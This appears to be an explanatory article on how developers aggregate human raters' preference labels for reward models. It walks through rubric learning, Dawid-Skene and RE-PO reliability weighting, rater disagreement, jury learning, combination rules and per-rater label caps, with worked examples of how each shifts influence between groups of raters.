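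A developer can build a rubric without using anything the raters wrote. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could add notes explaining their choices, but the researchers built the rubric from the choices alone. They showed a language model ten comparisons at a time, with the person's choice in each, and asked for ten criteria that would explain the choices. After five rounds, the model merged duplicate criteria. In one run this left 12 criteria, three about the use of personal details and nine about the quality and form of the answers.

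The researchers then used people's choices to learn how much each criterion should count. The weighted criteria predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose data was not used in training, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without a rubric. That is a useful gain from only 291 pairs, and eloquent participants had no special opportunity to shape it.

People still had unequal influence, for a different reason. Each rubric drew on at most 50 comparisons, so the people who made those comparisons helped determine the criteria, while everyone else in the training set could affect only how the criteria were weighted. The language model also limited the criteria, because a preference it couldn't put into words had no criterion of its own.

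### Measuring what clear writers gain

Written feedback plausibly favours articulate raters. Llama 3's editing step lets them write winning answers, and a model trained on explanations can learn more from a clear one than from "A is nicer". But training on choices alone gives raters the same influence however well they explain their choices, and it also worked better in HelpSteer2-Preference.

No published study appears to have measured how much influence good writers gain from their explanations. HelpSteer2-Preference would allow a first test, because many of its pairs have several explanations. A researcher could take pairs with at least two explanations favouring the same answer, then train one model on the clearest explanation for each pair and another on the least clear. Both models would learn the same choices between the same answers, so if they disagreed about new answers more than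 two models trained on randomly chosen explanations did, the explanations would account for the extra disagreement.

The clearer explanations might also contain better ideas. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the ideas, the researcher could have an AI model rewrite the unclear explanations in good prose without adding any reasons, then train a third model on the results. If the third model rated new answers like the model trained on clear explanations, the wording would have mattered. If it still rated them like the model trained on unclear explanations, the good writers would have gained their influence by noticing different things.

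Researchers could use MultiPref to find out whose preferences gain influence when a reward model is trained on written justifications, since the dataset includes justifications and identifies its 227 raters. They could grade each rater's writing, train one reward model on choices alone and another on choices with justifications, and compare their scores on unseen pairs to see whether adding the justifications moved the scores towards the better writers' preferences.

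## Weighting raters by reliability and combining their disagreements

When several people judge the same pairs of answers, a developer can give less weight to raters who often disagree with the rest. Whether that improves the data depends on whether those raters are careless or just have different tastes.

### How the Dawid-Skene method scores raters

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method of reliability weighting in 1979, for use in medicine. If you knew the right answers, you could tell which raters were accurate, and if you knew which raters were accurate, you could work out the right answers. The method starts with neither:

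1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, write the two alternating steps as

y_i = the answer y that maximises p(y) × ∏_j p(z_ij | y, w_j)

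w_j = the reliability w that maximises p(w) × ∏_i p(z_ij | y_i, w)

Here z_ij is the label that rater j gave item i, y_i is the current guess for that item, and w_j is the rater's reliability. The terms p(y) and p(w) are starting assumptions about answers and raters. The full method gives each rater a table of error rates, which can show that a rater often mistakes wolves for dogs but rarely dogs for wolves, though a single accuracy figure per rater is enough to see how the method works.

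Suppose five people answer ten yes-or-no questions about houseplants. Ana, Ben and Cal agree on all ten, and Dee and Eli give the opposite answer on four. Ana, Ben and Cal therefore match the majority every time. A perfect record would give them infinite weight, so the calculation adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record.

| Raters | Matches with the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight of each (log-odds) |
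|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal | 10 of 10 | 92% | 2.40 |
| Dee, Eli | 6 of 10 | 58% | 0.34 |

On the four disputed questions, the vote was 3 to 2. With the new weights it is 7.19 to 0.67, which makes the majority's answer more than 99.8% likely to be right. Another round of reweighting hardly changes these results.

The weights also apply to new questions. If Cal sides with Dee and Eli on an eleventh question, they have three of the five votes, but Ana and Ben win the weighted vote by 4.80 to 3.07. This is good if Dee and Eli know little about plants.

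The Dawid-Skene method can work well when right answers exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on twelve simulated raters, including two adversarial ones who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, while majority vote recovered 87.3%. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's lead fell to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

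### When the dissenters have a different taste

Suppose the same five people compare ten pairs of answers. In six pairs, one answer contains an obvious mistake, and everybody picks the other. In the remaining four, both answers are correct, but one is stated flatly and the other is hedged. Ana, Ben and Cal prefer the flat answers, while Dee and Eli prefer the hedged ones.

The pattern of labels is the same as before, so the weights are too. Dee and Eli each count for about a seventh as much as Ana, although neither has made a mistake. The four disputed pairs would give flat answers a score lead of 0.41 with equal weights, compared with 6.5 with Dawid-Skene weights.

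If all ten pairs had been about tone, Dee and Eli would have matched the majority on none of them. Each would have an estimated accuracy of 8% and a weight of −2.40, so the method would count their choice of a hedged answer as evidence for the flat one. It can't distinguish people whose taste is the opposite of the majority's from the simulation's adversarial raters.

A developer could check whether raters dissent on the same questions. The basic method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If Dee and Eli had each made four random mistakes in ten questions, the chance that both would make them on the same four would be 1 in 210. Such closely matched dissent suggests a shared view, but it could also come from a shared misreading of the instructions, so someone would still have to read the disputed pairs or ask the raters.

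Dawid-Skene is an unpromising remedy for overweighting. It ignores how strongly people state their preferences, so it doesn't directly reward emphasis. But it gives more weight to decisive raters who share the majority's taste, and less to hesitant raters whatever their taste, because hesitant raters match the majority less often. It can also favour prolific raters. With the imaginary answers added, a rater who matches the majority on 100 out of 100 items gets a weight of 4.62 per label, nearly twice the 2.40 for one who matches on 10 out of 10.

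### Reliability weighting in preference training

Dawid-Skene needs several people's labels on the same items, which most preference datasets lack. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by comparing each rater with the language model in training. For every label, they calculate the probability w that it is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. The label's loss is then

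−w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p)

so a label that is probably wrong counts partly for the answer the rater rejected. A rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels. In practice, the method updates it gradually as training goes through the data.

If a rater with a reliability of 90% picks a hedged answer that the model gives only a 5% chance of winning, the label is only 32% likely to be correct by this formula. Training then pushes the scores towards the hedged answer with a force of 0.27, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. At a reliability of 50% the force is zero, and below that training pushes the scores away from the hedged answer.

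Applying this to the earlier pool of forty decisive and sixty hesitant raters would make the imbalance much worse, because the decisive raters' labels are more predictable. Suppose the pool's labels are the only data and every rater's reliability starts at 90%, the value Cao and colleagues used. Repeating the updates raises the predicted win rate of flat answers from 59% to at least 95%. It also lowers the hesitant raters' estimated reliability to about one third, so their labels are treated as evidence for the opposite choice.

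Real raters would rarely do this badly, because they also judge many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Cao and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, which identifies 227 raters, and most of the reliability estimates were close to 100%. A smaller group had clearly lower estimates, whichever starting value they chose for the estimates.

Reliability weighting raised a Llama 3 model's win rate against a set of reference answers from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. These rates come from an AI judge and are adjusted for answer length. A different AI judge found similar gains. The paper's largest gain, 7 points, came from a dataset without rater identities. The researchers treated all its labels as one person's, so that gain doesn't measure the effect of weighting people differently.

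The researchers checked the reliability estimates only against added noise. They corrupted some of the labels in copies of a dataset and found that the estimates closely followed the true error rates. But someone with unusual values doesn't choose at random. MultiPref does contain real disagreements, but the researchers described its low-scoring raters as noisy without testing whether they were careless or liked different answers.

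The estimates also depended on the model, and were generally more tightly clustered with Llama than with Mistral for the same raters and labels. This method's reliability estimates therefore partly reflect agreement with the model, which could help prolific raters. They supply more of the training data, so the model's predictions will tend to match their choices, and this will raise their estimated reliability.

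### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that many of MultiPref's dissenters weren't careless. It examines the pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight. These disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples from both datasets and recorded why raters had probably disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the five most common overall.

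| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements were at least partly about taste or what the user had meant, but some disagreement is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

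In theory, a developer can represent a dispute by keeping every label, since an even split should give the two answers equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on majority votes and another on all the labels. On MultiPref pairs with strong agreement, keeping every label lowered the average predicted chance of the favoured answer winning from 79% to 67%. But the model trained on all the labels still favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

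The researchers tested whether reward models gave disputed pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones. On their measure, a model that separated the two perfectly would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority votes scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 0.482 and 0.489. Keeping every label is therefore not enough, because a reward model also has to predict from the text which new pairs will divide people.

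Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict how much people will disagree about an answer. One gave each answer an average score and a spread, and reached 0.615 on MultiPref with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred answer. Another predicted how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, and reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 with a small loss of accuracy.

Neither model changes any rater's weight, but a developer could use them to find disputed pairs and handle those separately. That would stop the group with firmer preferences from deciding questions of taste by default. However, with scores this far below 1, the models would miss many disputes and flag many pairs on which people agree.

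### Giving each rater a separate vote

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) warn in *Dealing with Disagreements* that, compared with majority voting, weighting raters to match the majority more closely "may cause further marginalization to under-represented perspectives." Reliability weighting can discount dissenters on every item, not just those on which the majority outvotes them.

One proposal is to model each rater separately. A shared language model reads the text, and a small output layer for each rater predicts that rater's judgment. The developer can then take a majority vote of the predictions.

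Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with at least three people judging each post. The separate predictions, combined by vote, scored 59.5 on a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority votes. The extra layers increased training time only from 20.5 to 22 minutes.

In the pool of forty and sixty raters, each rater's layer would predict a vote for the side that rater leans towards, so the hedged answer would win by 60 to 40. Each rater would have one vote, regardless of how firm their preferences were or how many labels they gave.

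Predicting a rater's vote takes a lot of labels from that rater, though. The team also tested the method on six emotions in a dataset with 82 raters, 29 of whom had supplied fewer than 1,000 labels. Separate modelling beat the standard method on only two emotions with everyone included and on four after the team dropped the 29, although most of the differences were small. Prolific raters can therefore regain an advantage if a developer leaves out everyone else.

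Davani and colleagues also suggest using only the best-performing output layers. If "best-performing" means closest to the majority, this would exclude the same people their warning is about.

### Choosing a jury

A developer can go further and decide who gets a vote. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, the developer specifies a jury of, say, twelve people by traits such as gender, race and politics. For each new item, the system:

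1. Draws raters from the dataset to fill the twelve seats.
2. Predicts how each of them would judge the item.
3. Combines the twelve predictions by majority vote or by averaging.
4. Repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the middle result.

The researchers tested it on 107,620 online comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. When the model was given each rater's identity, its average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everyone. A version given raters' demographic groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so group labels were a poor substitute for individual identity. Predictions improved most for Black raters, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

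Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable juries had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, and they changed 14% of the classifications. So the choice of raters matters, at least for toxicity, but the study doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

Prolific raters get no extra votes on a jury, because each person fills at most one seat, however many labels they supplied. The jury's effect on emphatic raters depends on how the developer combines the predictions. Suppose nine jurors would rate a comment 0.5 and three would rate it 4. The average is 1.375, which is above the system's threshold of 1 for "toxic", so the three emphatic jurors prevail. In a majority vote, they would lose nine to three. Taking the median result of many juries protects against an unusual draw of jurors, but a few extreme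 ratings can still raise each jury's average above the threshold.

Jury learning also gives the developer a lot of power. Moderators could choose juries by demographic traits because the dataset recorded them. Anyone who wanted to reserve seats for hesitant people, or limit seats for assertive ones, would first have to measure those traits.

Other methods choose the voters automatically or aim for a particular population. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts which group a statement targets and then how members of that group would rate it. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains AI judges to estimate what share of a chosen population would prefer each answer. In its tests, 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, although the two datasets also used different training methods. That would help developers who can afford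 only one label per pair, but the "population" was Google's Gemini model playing different personas, so the result needs repeating with people. If decisive raters' choices skew the labels, an accurate estimate of the split in those labels will be skewed too.

### Averages, majorities and unanimous verdicts

Simpler rules also change who has influence, and majority voting can even help a decisive minority. In the pool of forty and sixty, if a developer has three random raters judge each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, the flat answer's share rises from 59% to 63%. With five raters, it rises to 67%.

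The best comparison of such rules is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person judged five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and had an AI model score the results.

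| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. The unanimous rule did worst, but it also had far less data, since people disagreed on 85% of the answers and only about 260 of the 1,761 would have been left. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as taking one per answer. The extra ratings can't explain why averaging did so well, because averaging also produced one rating per answer.

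The two most effective rules can both give emphatic raters more influence. Suppose two people rate an answer's toxicity 3, the middle of the scale. If a third rates it 4, the average rounds to 3, but if the third rates it 5, the average rounds to 4. A majority vote gives 3 in both cases. The five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a two-point scale did (0.242 compared with 0.198). Strong ratings thus seem to have carried useful information, at least for reducing toxicity, but a rule that does this well may still overweight the people who object to toxicity most.

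Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings, using the same number from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

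An AI judge decided what counted as emotionally aware, and its standards may have been closer to those of liberal and White participants, so these results don't show that some groups give better feedback. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Balancing the groups would leave most of these disagreements unresolved.

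### Letting raters accept several answers

A developer can also let raters accept more than one answer instead of choosing a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. The paper opens with the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both years can be reasonable answers.

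Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. On 85 of them (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so a rule that picks one winner would have discarded all but one of these answers. Answers in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people often found several answers acceptable, but it isn't evidence of distinct camps. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the discarded answers on local or cultural grounds.

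Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. Yes-or-no judgments would remove the extra influence a "much better" mark can have. But if the developer still picks a winner from the totals, fussy raters will have more say than generous ones, since accepting only the flat answer helps it win, while accepting all three leaves the order unchanged.

### Limiting how many labels one person supplies

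The simplest way to limit the influence of prolific raters is to cap how much each one contributes. In the earlier example, 20 prolific raters supply 80% of the data and choose flat answers 60% of the time, while 100 others choose them 40% of the time. With 100,000 labels, each prolific rater supplies 4,000 and each of the others 200.

| Rule | Labels kept | Prolific raters' share | Flat answers' share |
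|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100,000 | 80% | 56% |
| At most 1,000 per person | 40,000 | 50% | 50% |
| At most 200 per person | 24,000 | 17% | 43% |

The strictest cap gives everyone equal weight but discards more than three quarters of the data. A developer could instead keep every label and count each prolific rater's labels at a quarter of their normal weight. This gives the same balance as a cap of 1,000. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the weighted labels are as informative as 64,000 equally weighted ones, whereas that cap leaves 40,000.

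Neither approach would reduce the influence of emphatic or decisive raters. In the pool of forty and sixty, everyone supplies the same number of labels, so a uniform cap leaves the flat answer with 59%. A cap also limits prolific raters whether they have unusual tastes or are just good at the job. If the 20 prolific raters were much more accurate than the others, it would discard some of the best labels.

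No published study appears to have tested a cap on labels per rater in preference training. Ali and colleagues' participants all judged the same number of answers, and raters in the jury experiment mostly supplied similar numbers of labels, so neither study could show what a cap does. A researcher could test one on a dataset in which a few identified people supplied most of the labels. One reward model would train on a capped version, and another on the full dataset with the same number of labels removed at random, to separate the effect of the cap from that of having less data. If the capped model better predicted the choices of new raters, and of people who had supplied few labels, the cap would have been worth the lost data.
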